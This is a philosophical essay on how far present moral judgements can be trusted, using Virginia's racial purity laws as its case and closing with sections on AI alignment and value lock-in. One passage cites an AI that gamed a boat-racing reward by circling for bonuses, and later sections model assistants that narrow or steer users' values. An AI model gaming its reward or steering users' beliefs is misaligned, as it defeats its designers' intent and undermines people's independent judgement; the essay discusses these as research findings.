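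Philip Kitcher thinks morality exists to remedy failures of altruism. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he argues that people should settle moral questions as they would in an ideal conversation, one that includes everyone affected, relies on the best available information, and commits participants to finding an outcome everyone could live with.

Such a conversation would probably have condemned the Racial Integrity Act. But it never takes place, so somebody has to imagine what the others would say, and Condorcet imagined the slaves' side badly. Smyth compares hypothetical tests of this kind to judging colour under a red light. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on an object can go on believing that the object is red only if they have evidence that people with good eyesight would see it as red in normal light. It isn't enough that people might. Kitcher's ideal therefore gives us reason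 to trust our judgements only where our actual discussions have come close to it.

### Safety and fear

Buchanan and Powell list several conditions that make moral judgements more reliable. People need accurate information, including about what happens when a society follows a norm. They also need to hear from those who disagree, to know how norms have changed before and what the alternatives are, and to have ways of countering predictable biases. Plecker would have claimed to meet the first condition, since he had the science of his day and an enormous archive. Almost everyone thinks they are well informed, but it is harder to be mistaken about who was allowed to speak, so hearing from those who disagree is a more useful condition for comparing ourselves with the past.

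These conditions partly depend on moral progress a society has already made. Buchanan and Powell think a society may have to reduce an injustice before most of its members can see how bad it was, because discrimination produces evidence that seems to justify it. This helps explain why progress was so slow. It also means we may be misjudging people whose lives we still restrict.

Buchanan and Powell also have a theory about why people exclude outsiders. They call wider moral concern a "luxury good", because it spreads when people are safe and prosperous and shrinks when they feel threatened. For our distant ancestors, strangers could bring violence or disease. Trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only losing a chance to cooperate.

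Suppose trusting a dangerous stranger does a person a hundred times as much harm as avoiding a harmless one. Avoiding any stranger with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous would then do less harm on average than trusting them. Someone who followed this rule would avoid many harmless people. If evolution shaped human fears in this way, people who feel threatened will tend to overestimate the danger from outsiders.

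The threat doesn't have to be real. Buchanan and Powell describe how Nazi propagandists portrayed Jews as a bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, and relied on teachers and other trusted experts to spread the message. Leaders who invent such threats can undo moral progress quickly, so our advantage over the past may be temporary.

A sceptic could say that prosperity has given us different values rather than better ones. Buchanan and Powell partly answer this by arguing that fear distorts beliefs about how dangerous other people are, and those beliefs can be false. Safe people can make the opposite mistake and underestimate real dangers. But the theory is about people who see threats that aren't there, so it doesn't show that someone who admires purity without fearing anyone is wrong.

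### Did they choose not to know?

Michele Moody-Adams argues that much past ignorance was "affected", meaning that people chose not to know something important that they could easily have found out. Slave-owners, for example, profited from slavery, so they had a motive not to examine it closely. If she is right, many people who seemed unable to see their mistake chose not to look, which undermines the premise that they could not tell from the inside that they were wrong.

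Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, thinks people sometimes choose not to know that a practice is wrong, but doubts that Aristotle did. Aristotle had every reason not to question slavery, yet he examined it, knew of the objections and still concluded that some slavery was natural. He had probably never worked beside slaves, and slavery itself hid what they could do. Benson's other example is a Greek slave who grew up thinking of slavery as a fact of life. It would be unfair to expect him to work out for himself that it was unjust, and it seems absurd to say that he chose not to know.

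*Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* defends a position between these two, that moral ignorance often results from vice without any deliberate decision to stay ignorant. A master too arrogant to listen to his servants, for instance, may never notice that he is missing anything. *Knowing Better* similarly distinguishes wilful ignorance from merely motivated ignorance. Its main example is what the philosopher Charles Mills called "white ignorance", which benefits some people because of their social position and harms others.

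These philosophers are mainly interested in blame, but what they say about motive also matters for how far we can trust our own moral judgement. We have no general advantage over people in the past, since we also prefer not to learn things that would be inconvenient to know. But we can check for this motive by asking what we would have to give up if a criticism of our way of life were correct, and whether we have examined that criticism as carefully as one that would require us to give up nothing.

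### What explains the belief in racial purity?

A theory of error for racial purity should explain why white Virginians valued purity in particular, not just why they treated other people badly. The table shows how well each explanation does this and whether we have escaped the cause it identifies.

| Explanation | Does it predict belief in racial purity? | Are we free of the same cause? |
|---|---|---|
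| False beliefs about heredity | Partly: it predicts support for the law, but not support that survived doubts about the science | Mostly, on this subject |
| Class and self-interest | Partly: it predicts white supremacy more than a concern with pure ancestry | No |
| Religion | Weakly, since believers also led campaigns against slavery | No |
| Poor consistency reasoning | No, though it fits the Pocahontas exception | No evidence that we are |
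| Failure to grasp a self-evident truth | No: it would fit any moral error equally well | Nobody knows |
| Excluding the injured | It predicts that the belief would last, not that it would arise | Largely on race, less so elsewhere |
| Fear of outsiders | Yes | Only while people feel safe |
| Motivated ignorance | Partly: it predicts that supporters would avoid criticism | No |

Virginia's example supports Smyth's doubts about factual error, since Judge Holt and the state's lawyers in the *Loving* case questioned the science without giving up the law's purpose. For people like them, the argument from heredity was a rationalisation, though it may well have persuaded legislators who had no strong views.

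Fear best explains why the ideal was purity. Under an ordinary theory of inheritance, one Black ancestor among sixteen should matter about a sixteenth as much as sixteen. But the 1924 Act disqualified anyone with a "trace". People think this way about contamination, where one drop of sewage spoils a glass of water. Plecker was a public health doctor, and he wrote about "near white" families much as he might have written about carriers of a disease. But these families posed no real danger to white Virginians, and Plecker complained that most of the public was not alarmed enough. So fear probably explains the activists better than it explains everyone who went along with them.

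Plecker is also a difficult case for Moody-Adams, because he did investigate, spending decades studying birth records. However, he investigated only who was white, not whether it mattered. When Native Americans disputed his records, he assumed they were trying to pass as something they weren't, so their protests seemed to him to confirm his suspicions. This looks more like motivated ignorance than a choice not to know.

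Most likely, fear made racial purity attractive to the activists, self-interest made it convenient for other white people, and the exclusion of Black and Native Virginians protected it from criticism. Fear and self-interest are still with us, but the exclusion has greatly lessened. Black and Native Virginians can now vote, hold office and marry whom they like, and anyone who proposed a new racial registry would have to answer them. On race, then, we are better placed than the legislators of 1924, and we have evidence for this beyond our confidence that we are right.

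### Which present practices would fail the same check?

Being better placed to judge questions of race does not make us better placed to judge everything. Under some present practices, as under Virginia's racial laws, the people who decide benefit, and the people who are harmed have little or no say.

Farming animals is the clearest example. The animals can't take part in the debate, most of us like meat, and several American states have made it a crime to film secretly on farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws. Such laws come close to affected ignorance. We can still learn something from how animals behave, much as Anderson learns from slaves who escaped. If a sow bites the bars of her crate for hours, a vet can judge whether she is in distress.

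Prisons also do badly, since almost every American state bars people from voting while they serve sentences for serious crimes. Immigration law affects people who have no vote in the country that refuses them entry, and voters often think about it when they are afraid. Future generations can't object to anything we do.

A practice can fail this check and still be right. Toddlers have no say in whether they are vaccinated, and most would refuse. Prisoners have an interest in shorter sentences even when their sentences are fair. Failing the check shows only that those who approve of a practice have not had to defend it to the people it affects, so their approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

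A community can also pass the check and still be wrong about what is good. The imaginary valley where everyone prizes ancestors from the east bank excludes nobody from its debates. People who give up happy marriages for their family trees are free to complain, but they share the ideal and blame bad luck. Many Chinese women whose mothers had bound their feet likewise believed it was for the best. Listening to the people who bear the costs can reveal a harm that others have overlooked, but it won't reveal that an ideal is mistaken if they share it.

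## Could there be higher values that we do not know?

An ideal that a whole community shares might prove mistaken in light of a value that nobody yet recognises. The argument from past error depends on this possibility, but "unknown higher values" can mean several things, some much less threatening than others.

### Moral features that nobody has noticed

In *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, Laskowski (2017) argues that some morally important features of the world will always escape us. He starts with the simple theory that people should do whatever brings the most pleasure at the time. Suppose someone can garden (12 units of pleasure), go to the dump (8) or paint the house (−15). The theory correctly implies that they should garden.

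But these jobs need preparation. Fetching the garden tools would reduce the person's pleasure by 1 unit, whereas loading the truck for the dump would increase it by 1. According to the theory, the person should therefore load the truck. They then have no chance to garden, and they end up with 9 units when they could have had 11. The theory doesn't account for actions coming in sequences.

Philosophers can repair the theory by judging whole sequences, but they then find other cases it doesn't handle. Suppose Alf's ex-fiancée invites him to her wedding. It would be best if he went and behaved well, but he is immature and would behave badly, so he should probably stay away. The theory therefore has to distinguish what people could do from what they would do. Laskowski infers from a long history of such repairs that they will never end, and that nobody will therefore ever know the complete truth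 about ethics. He adds that people can still know a great deal of it.

This is a good reason to be modest about moral theories, but not much of a reason to distrust ordinary moral judgements. A judgement about Alf exposed the gap in the theory, and anyone who distrusted that judgement would have had no reason to change the theory. Most of the gaps Laskowski describes also call only for refinements, and don't suggest that what people value is worthless.

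### A good that our ideas only approach

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that goodness is real but has an "indefinable and non-representable character" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022). In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who thinks her son has married a vulgar, noisy girl. The woman suspects she is being snobbish and jealous, so she looks again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and cheerful. The girl's behaviour hasn't changed, but the woman has learned to see her more fairly, and could always learn to see her more fairly still.

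Murdoch thought selfishness was the main obstacle to seeing people fairly. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that she credited this picture of the mind to Freud and presented it as a secular version of original sin. Taliaferro and Evans (2026), in *Iris Murdoch and the Transcendent*, describe her Good as able to transform people and lead them to give up their self-centredness. Plecker is a hard case for this view, since he gave decades of his life to a cause and worried at eighty-five about who would carry it on. Murdoch would probably answer that he was selfish in the sense that matters, because he never looked fairly at people like the mother in Lynchburg.

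*Iris Murdoch's Good* stresses that Murdoch thought the Good both transcendent and immanent, meaning that it lies beyond anything people have fully grasped but that they already perceive it, however dimly, in ordinary life. A clearer view of it might correct the woman's opinion of her daughter-in-law again, but would hardly show that fairness was worthless.

The philosopher Robert Adams reaches a similar position in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He identifies the Good with God and holds that other things are good by resembling God. No human standard can capture God completely, so people should stay willing to criticise every standard they have. But Adams also thinks people must already be right about much of what is good. What the word "good" refers to depends partly on what they recognise and admire as good, so if they were wrong about nearly all of those things, they would not be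 talking about goodness.

Adams's argument limits how strange an unknown value could be. Suppose someone proposed a value by which friendship, health and kindness were bad, and which had no connection with anything people have ever cared about. It is hard to see why anyone should call it good. But the argument protects only the bulk of present judgements, and any one of them could still be wrong, even one that a whole society holds dear.

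### Goods that judge other goods

The philosopher Charles Taylor describes a more threatening possibility in *Sources of the Self* (1989). He thinks that some goods, which he calls hypergoods, are "incomparably more important than the others" and provide the standpoint for judging those others (quoted in gcarkner, 2012). Equal respect for everyone is one of his main examples. People who accepted it used it to condemn distinctions of rank and sex that earlier generations had treasured. A future hypergood might lead people to condemn patriotism or romantic love in the same way.

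A hypergood is hard to judge by a neutral standard because it is supposed to be the standard for everything else. Taylor instead judges the change from one view to another. The change is a gain if it clears up a confusion in the earlier view or takes account of something the earlier view left out. The move from racial purity to racial equality passes this test because people who made it had to take account of lives that Virginia's lawmakers had ignored. Plecker thought his own view was a gain too, because he believed earlier generations had ignored the laws of heredity. But he was wrong about those laws, so in this case the test can tell a real gain from an apparent one.

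Blattberg's *What's Wrong with Hypergoods* criticises Taylor for blurring the difference between interpreting something and creating it. This difference is important to the argument from past error. If future people discover a hypergood, our judgements may already be failing by its standard. But if they create one, that standard doesn't exist yet, so our judgements can't be failing by it now, though our descendants may still disapprove of us.

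Unknown higher values might instead be whatever we would value if we knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly. The idea that people in this position would agree is important in the theories of Michael Smith, Frank Jackson and Derek Parfit. Laskowski points out that agreement wouldn't be enough, because ideal thinkers who were otherwise like us could all miss the same morally important feature. It's also unclear that they would agree. Judge Holt knew how weak the racial definitions were and still wanted to preserve the white race, and nobody has shown that more facts and better logic would have changed his mind.

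### Goodhart's law without true values

Murdoch and Adams think there is a standard that our judgements can fall short of. Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, proposes discussing Goodhart's law without assuming one. People who apply the law to AI often imagine that humans have a set of true values, that a machine learns an imperfect copy of them, and that pursuing the copy hard leads to disaster. Steiner objects that humans are physical systems with no true values written inside them. To say what someone values, an observer has to make choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times, and different reasonable choices give different answers.

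Steiner therefore compares these answers without assuming that one of them is true. In familiar situations they mostly agree. For example, researchers once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score, and it learned to circle and collect bonuses without ever finishing the race. On any sensible account of what the programmers wanted, they wanted the boat to finish. In very strange situations the accounts conflict, and Steiner thinks a machine should avoid pushing the world into such situations. He doesn't believe that an indescribably good world is to be found among them. Where accounts conflict, he would consult people's preferences about how others should interpret them, and he accepts that this is circular.

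One critic replies that if pursuing a proxy is dangerous even when true values provide a definite target, it is no safer without one.

An observer could say that Plecker valued public health, white dominance or unmixed ancestry, and each account fits much of what he did. If Steiner is right, there may be no further fact about which of them he really valued, so we should be wary of saying that purity was "really" a proxy for something else. On the health account, Plecker failed by his own standards because he was wrong about heredity. On the other two, he largely got what he wanted, and comparing the accounts can't show that he was wrong to want it. Steiner asks how a machine should learn what people value, not whether they are right to value it.

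If there are no true values, it also makes no sense to say that our judgements may be wrong by the standard of true values we don't know. We are left only with the milder worry that our values would conflict with one another in conditions we haven't yet met.

### Do unknown goods undermine ordinary judgement?

If there are higher values we don't know, one of them could always outweigh the reasons we do know. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether it follows that we can't trust any judgement about what to do.

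Their debate starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as a fawn burning to death in a forest fire. William Rowe argued that since nobody can think of a good that would justify God in allowing such things, there probably isn't one, and so there is probably no God. Sceptical theists reply that we shouldn't expect to see God's reasons. Michael Bergmann, for example, says we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of the goods there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares us to a gardener who has grown only habaneros and so shouldn't draw conclusions about all hot peppers. The goods we know of are likewise not a random sample of all goods.

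Bergmann claims only that we have no good reason to think the known goods are representative. He thinks atheists should accept this too. His claim is very close to the idea that we may be ignorant of higher values, so objections to one are likely to apply to the other.

Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, object that Bergmann's reasoning would paralyse ordinary moral judgement. If you could stop a murder at no risk to yourself, you would have a strong reason to do so. You would conclude, because you could think of no reason not to, that there was none and that you should step in. Bergmann rejects this kind of inference when Rowe makes it. But if some unknown good might justify God in permitting the murder, some unknown good might also justify you in permitting it.

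They give an everyday example of why probabilities matter. Eating Weetbix for breakfast might somehow decide the next federal election. People ignore this possibility because they rightly think its probability is negligible. Someone who refused to estimate that probability could only choose a breakfast by the equivalent of tossing a coin.

Bergmann and Michael Rea reply that theists can rely on God's commands to prevent evil. This doesn't help someone who worries about unknown values but doesn't believe in God. They also argue that you should save a child from murder even though, for all you know, the child will grow up to destroy the world. In their view, it is enough that no investigation you had time for would be likely to reveal a reason to let the child die. Almeida and Oppy answer in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea* that you also need to judge such a reason improbable. If you can say only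 that its probability lies between 0 and 1, you have no basis for a decision.

Daniel Howard-Snyder defends sceptical theism with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If our duties depend on facts we often can't know, such as all the consequences of an act, then we should already be in doubt about them, whatever we think about unknown goods. If they depend on facts we can know, then unknown goods give us no reason to doubt them. This is a good defence of duties such as keeping a promise, but it works less well against unknown values, because a new value could change which facts our duties depend on.

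Other sceptical theists suggest that the goods we know may be representative of those relevant to human choices, even if not of those relevant to God's. But the argument from past error is about human choices, so this reply would simply deny its conclusion.

The best response is probably to accept that we may not know all the goods while still judging how likely it is that an unknown one would change the answer. Failing to find a reason is some evidence that there isn't one, and a better search makes that evidence stronger. A doctor who drops a needle and sees no germs on it has learned nothing about whether it is clean, because germs are too small to see.

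Suppose there is a 20% chance that some unrecognised value condemns a practice, and a 50% chance that people would have noticed such a value by now if it existed. Since nobody has noticed one, the 20% falls to about 11%. If the chance of noticing were only 10%, the 20% would fall only to about 18%. The chance of noticing is closer to 10% when the people searching benefit from the practice and their society silences those whom the practice harms.

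### How much should unknown values count?

Suppose the reasons we know about favour one act over another by 10 units, and unknown values may increase or reduce this lead. We can model their effect as a normally distributed term with a mean of zero, so that they are as likely to favour one act as the other. The standard deviation (spread) of this term measures how much they might matter.

The expected lead is 10 + 0 = 10 units whatever the spread. The act is actually better if the unknown term is above −10, which has probability Φ(10/spread), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The last column of the table shows the most units it would be worth giving up to learn the unknown values before choosing.

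| Spread of unknown values | Expected lead | Chance that the act is best | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 69% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 58% | 15.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 54% | 35.1 |

With a spread of 50, someone who chooses the act has a 42% chance of being wrong, but the alternative is more likely to be wrong. Great ignorance is a strong reason to find out more, but not to do the opposite of what the known reasons favour.

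A determined sceptic will refuse to grant that the unknown values have a mean of zero. The argument for zero is that we have no reason to expect them to favour either choice. For every unknown good that we might lose by preventing a murder, we can imagine another that we might lose by permitting it. The calculation also assumes that enormous unknown values are very rare. If they were common enough, the term for unknown values would have no mean, and we couldn't use the calculation to decide what to do.

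The choice would be reversed only if the mean were below −10. To conclude that it is, we would need evidence about whether unknown values tend to count for or against the act, which a record of past corrections could provide. Suppose later generations re-examined many practices that benefited the people in charge and burdened people with no say, and found an average of 12 units of uncounted harm. A new practice of the same kind, with a known lead of 10, would then have an expected deficit of 2. The record could also favour the act, if values discovered later had usually supported what people already thought right. We can't infer which way to adjust an unrelated judgement just from the fact that people were once wrong about racial purity.

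### When a higher value overrides decency

Racial purity was supposed to be a higher value that most people had failed to appreciate. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes how Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, used it to justify genocide. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler said that he was interested in other nations only for their "good blood" and their usefulness as slaves. He acknowledged that it was hard to see a thousand corpses lying side by side, and praised his men for enduring it while remaining "decent fellows". When his doctor protested at the suffering of the Jews, Himmler replied that it was "the curse of greatness that it must step over dead bodies".

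Bennett thinks that Himmler had a sincere but wicked morality, which conflicted with his sympathies. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this conflict. He treated ordinary decency as a lesser good, overridden by a greater one, and his revulsion as a burden to bear. In the calculation, the known reasons against murdering millions of people are enormous, and he had nothing to weigh against them except his conviction that German blood mattered more.

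In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn does the reverse. He is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him for robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed Huck. He sets off to turn Jim in. Then Jim calls him the only friend he has left, and when two slave-hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white. Huck believes he has done wrong out of weakness. Every argument he can think of supports turning Jim in, with only his feeling for Jim against it.

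Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies. He thinks something like this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, who saw men die in the First World War and came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Huck can't imagine revising his morality, so he gives it up and decides to do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a mistake, because principles help people act well when they feel mean or angry.

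He doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque" either. A mother who can't bear to hand her sick, frightened child to the doctor is acting on sympathy, and she may be wrong. People can also have little sympathy, or train themselves out of it. If they adjust their feelings to fit a principle, those feelings can't serve as a check on it. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, for example, argued that sinners deserved eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven would not pity them because God did not.

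*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply to Bennett's essay, takes him to hold that a victory of sympathy over morality may be a good thing but is also a victory of irrationality over reason. If that is his view, he underrates what Huck knows. Huck has travelled with Jim and heard him plan to buy his wife and children out of slavery. He can't turn his feelings into an argument, but they reflect what freedom means to Jim, which his principles leave out.

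Sympathy is most useful as a warning against cruelty to people we can see. It is less reliable when the victims are far away or unlike us, and it doesn't help us notice an ideal that is worthless but not cruel. In the imaginary valley where everyone prizes ancestors from the east bank, a kind neighbour would comfort a family whose line had broken, but would still believe they had lost something precious.

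## What should people do if some of their goods may be mistaken?

A driver who isn't sure there is enough petrol in the tank can fill up at the next station. Williams uses this example to introduce hedging, which means making a small sacrifice now to avoid the risk of a much larger loss. People can hedge against moral errors too. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter morally can become vegan in case they do.

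Williams gives three reasons why a society can't take precautions against all its possible moral errors. Many errors have opposites. A country that fights fewer foreign wars is less likely to kill people unjustly, but more likely to abandon people to a tyrant. Precautions also compete for resources, so money spent on protecting the environment can't also feed the hungry. Finally, a society can't take precautions against an error nobody has thought of.

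Hedging still makes sense when one choice risks a much more serious wrong than the other. For example, eating less meat is a small sacrifice for most people in rich countries, and hardly anyone thinks it is seriously wrong to eat lentils instead.

A society could also try to affect the world as little as possible, by doing only what it needs to survive or even letting itself die out. Williams accepts that this might reduce the risk of committing a wrong like murder or slavery. But it would leave people in need without help, and the society would learn nothing, so its children, he writes, "would be as ignorant as we are".

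### Finding errors sooner

Williams prefers to prepare for moral errors in general. To end a moral catastrophe, people have to recognise it and then be able to stop, and a society can get better at both before it knows what the catastrophe is.

Williams wants more research, and also better communication between disciplines and with the public. Suppose it is always wrong to kill self-aware beings needlessly. A philosopher might know this, a scientist might know that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer might know how to make a net that spares them. Dolphins will keep dying until someone combines these facts and convinces the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate fishing. Williams doubts that good ideas reliably spread, since many people still reject evolution or believe that vaccines cause autism.

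The history of moral change supports Williams more on communication than on research. Critics of duelling had good arguments for centuries before most gentlemen listened. Research can also serve a bad ideal. Williams gives the example of Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. Plecker's archive is a real case, because better records helped him enforce the Racial Integrity Act. Williams suggests reforming education, the media and perhaps the social hierarchy, but leaves the details to others. Giving a say to the people a practice harms would be a good start.

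### How much is it worth giving up?

Williams thinks it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust. He argues that if we are unknowingly committing a wrong on the same scale, ending it sooner also justifies "war-scale sacrifice". He lists measures to consider if we had reason to think they would work. People could live more austerely to pay for science and education, and give up some privacy so that researchers could collect more data. Schools could concentrate on the most talented children. Doctors could concentrate on keeping people productive and do less to prolong the lives or ease the suffering of the old and dying.

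Williams concedes that such extreme measures might be mistakes that later generations have to reverse, but this is a bigger problem than he allows. Productive people would decide to spend less on the dying, who would be harmed and might be too ill to object. Eugenicists also asked vulnerable people to suffer for a better future. A later generation could restore the money for pain relief, but it could not help people who had already died in pain.

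Invented figures can show what the argument depends on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a society is gravely wronging a million people a year without knowing it, and that a programme of sacrifice has a 10% chance of ending any such wrong five years sooner. On average, the programme would spare 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 million = 250,000 people. If it gravely harmed 20,000 people a year for twenty years, it would harm 400,000, so it would need a 16% chance of success to break even.

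Nobody knows the real chance, and Williams leaves it to sociologists to find out what speeds up moral progress. He compares us to a man who has growing urges to kill and ought to see a psychiatrist, even though going shopping instead would not be wrong in itself. This fairly illustrates a duty to prevent one's own future wrongs. But the man knows what he is likely to do and who might help him, and we know neither. So it seems reasonable to live more simply and spend more on research, but not to neglect the dying.

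### Laws that can change

Once people recognise a moral error, they also need the means to correct it. Williams points out that if Americans decided to stop eating meat, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs. He suggests saving for moral emergencies, as countries stockpile supplies for war, and designing towns and products that are easy to alter.

Laws can also make moral mistakes harder to correct. In 1861, as southern states were seceding, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have been wrong. In his view, a disastrous war was better than making the policy irrevocable.

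Williams criticises Prohibition for a similar reason. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol outright, when it could have given Congress the power to ban it. Later legislators would know more about the effects of the ban, but they couldn't lift it without a supermajority. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators who have seen it in operation vote to keep it.

A sunset clause probably wouldn't have helped in Virginia. If the Racial Integrity Act had expired after ten years, the legislature would almost certainly have renewed it, since legislators had tightened the rules in 1930. A sunset clause gives people with political power another chance to decide on a law, and the state had restricted Black citizens' right to vote.

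Making laws easy to change can also endanger good ones. The amendment the states ratified as the Thirteenth, in 1865, abolished slavery, and it is as hard to repeal as Prohibition was. Few people would want it to have had a sunset clause, although Williams says we should be suspicious of amendments that settle a policy. A better test may be whether a law leaves people free to challenge it. The Corwin Amendment would have helped keep millions of people without a legal voice, whereas abolition freed them to argue, organise and eventually vote. By this test, the right to vote deserves protection from easy repeal, unlike a ban on beer.

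### Pursuing goods less hard

The formal results on proxies suggest other precautions, because a slightly mistaken goal often does little harm until people pursue it to an extreme. A community can pursue each good less intensely, consider several goods at once and avoid acts it can't undo.

MacAskill suggests keeping several goods in view because their values may multiply rather than add. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money may still have a much worse life than most people if they are severely depressed. In his simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, although each factor averages 0.5.

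If goods do multiply, a community with ten units of effort to divide among five goods should put two units into each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If it puts six units into its favourite and one into each of the others, it gets only 6, and if it ignores one good, it gets nothing.

But this model makes a mistaken good more dangerous. If a community counts racial purity as one of the factors, it will conclude that no amount of happiness or justice can make up for losing that purity. A community that might be wrong about some of its goods should therefore not let the loss of any one of them outweigh all the others. The farmer's wife in Powell's newspaper series may well have valued racial purity, but her attachment to the mixed-race baby outweighed it, and she refused to hand the baby over.

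Caution also slows the correction of wrongs that people already recognise. Parliament's 1833 law against slavery in the colonies was cautious. Most of the people it freed had to go on working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838, and each year of delay deprived hundreds of thousands of people of a year of freedom. Calhoun was also urging caution when he warned that abolition would destroy southern society. MacAskill adds that a society can worry too much about moral error and become meddling or paranoid, which would stifle the freedom and openness that progress needs.

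Advice to avoid irreversible acts should also consider harm that is already happening. A government can reverse abolition, as France did in 1802, eight years after first abolishing slavery in its colonies, but nobody can give a person back a year spent in slavery. Restraint makes most sense when a community wants to impose burdens on others for an ideal it can't test, and least when people are already suffering and asking for relief.

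### Should AI share human values?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Many alignment proposals assume that these values are human preferences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, object that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". A powerful AI that faithfully served the Virginia legislature of 1924 would have enforced the Racial Integrity Act far more thoroughly than Plecker could.

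An AI could follow the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well, or the result of a referendum. It could also follow a specific principle, such as benefiting all sentient beings, or try to follow whatever moral theory is true. The last option wouldn't build today's errors into the system, but moral truth is much harder to measure than preferences.

Dale and Saad focus mainly on a different reason for doubt, that evolution may have shaped our values without regard to moral truth. They compare this to discovering that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If all our values arose this way, we couldn't choose values for an AI at all, because the judgement that it should follow the true moral theory would be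 equally suspect. If the problem affects only some values, such as our preference for our own species, we can use the others to correct them. Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach, based on giving several moral views a share of influence.

The historical record is a good reason not to copy human preferences uncritically, but it also includes people who opposed slavery and racial purity. Dale and Saad acknowledge that an AI acting on our values wouldn't obviously do worse than we do when we act on them. The danger depends largely on how much power the AI has and whether people can still correct it.

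The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the fear that human value is fragile should extend from AI to other people, since people's values also differ. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which everyone repeats the same blissful experience forever, but other people would find that future worthless. If slight differences in values are enough to ruin the future, we should fear other people with unlimited power almost as much as we fear a powerful AI. Someone who took this seriously might not even trust their own future self, whose values could change after reading a book or falling in love.

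Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects many people would create a far better world than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, and that some concern for what others want would make small differences in values matter less. He also points out that people have never had to share exactly the same values to live together, because laws and a balance of power stop any one person from reshaping the world. This fits the historical cases, in which the belief in racial purity did most harm when its supporters controlled the legislature, the courts and the birth records.

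### Could AI fix present values in place?

An AI that learns its values from people today may make those values harder to change, a problem researchers call value lock-in. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to prevent this by teaching AI systems how moral views change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of that time. They then tested whether other AI systems could keep up with changing values, predict them, and influence the simulated people without holding them back. They measured each model's values with about 5,100 questions and summarised the answers in nineteen scores.

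Updating the AI with each new century's preferences worked best in some tests, and a fairly complex way of projecting trends worked best in others. A simpler projection never worked best. The researchers called these results "merely exploratory". Nearly all the documents were in English, and the historical models reflected changes in values only to a limited extent.

A more basic problem is that the second and third tests treated closeness to later values as progress. Virginia's legal definition of "white" had already become stricter by 1910. An AI that projected this trend could have predicted the "no trace" rule of 1924, and a test of this kind would have counted that prediction as progress.

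*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related problem: AI systems that learn from people's choices can't tell how or why those people's moral preferences changed. Someone who changes their answer after learning about heredity may look the same as someone who changes it because they are tired.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by ProgressGym's project leader and others, models how lock-in might happen when people consult an AI that also learns from them. Users tell the AI what they believe, the AI repeats a version of it to everyone, and the users take this as independent confirmation. The group therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly.

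In the model, a trust level of 1 means trusting someone as much as oneself. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and each user's trust in the AI, is above 1. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If both levels fall to 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth.

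The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them consult an AI authority about political and social questions from Reddit. The group converged on an extreme view each time. Evidence from nearly 840,000 real chatbot conversations was mixed. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5. The range tended to narrow faster after updates to the models. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, and these models are now far out of date.

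It is also unclear how well the mathematical model applies to ethics. The model assumes that there is a true answer and that each person keeps receiving independent evidence about it. If people have less evidence about what is good, they may be easier to mislead than they are in the model.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models personal assistants that learn what a user values and then influence that user. An assistant with an outdated picture of its user's values pulls the user back towards their past values. Suppose the values that suit society's conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and the user adapts to them at rate *w*. The assistant updates its picture of the user at rate *λ* and pulls the user towards it with strength *α*. If we ignore friends and random changes, the equations imply that the user's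 values will eventually lag behind the suitable ones by (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*). An assistant whose pull is twice its rate of learning therefore makes the lag three times what it would be without the assistant.

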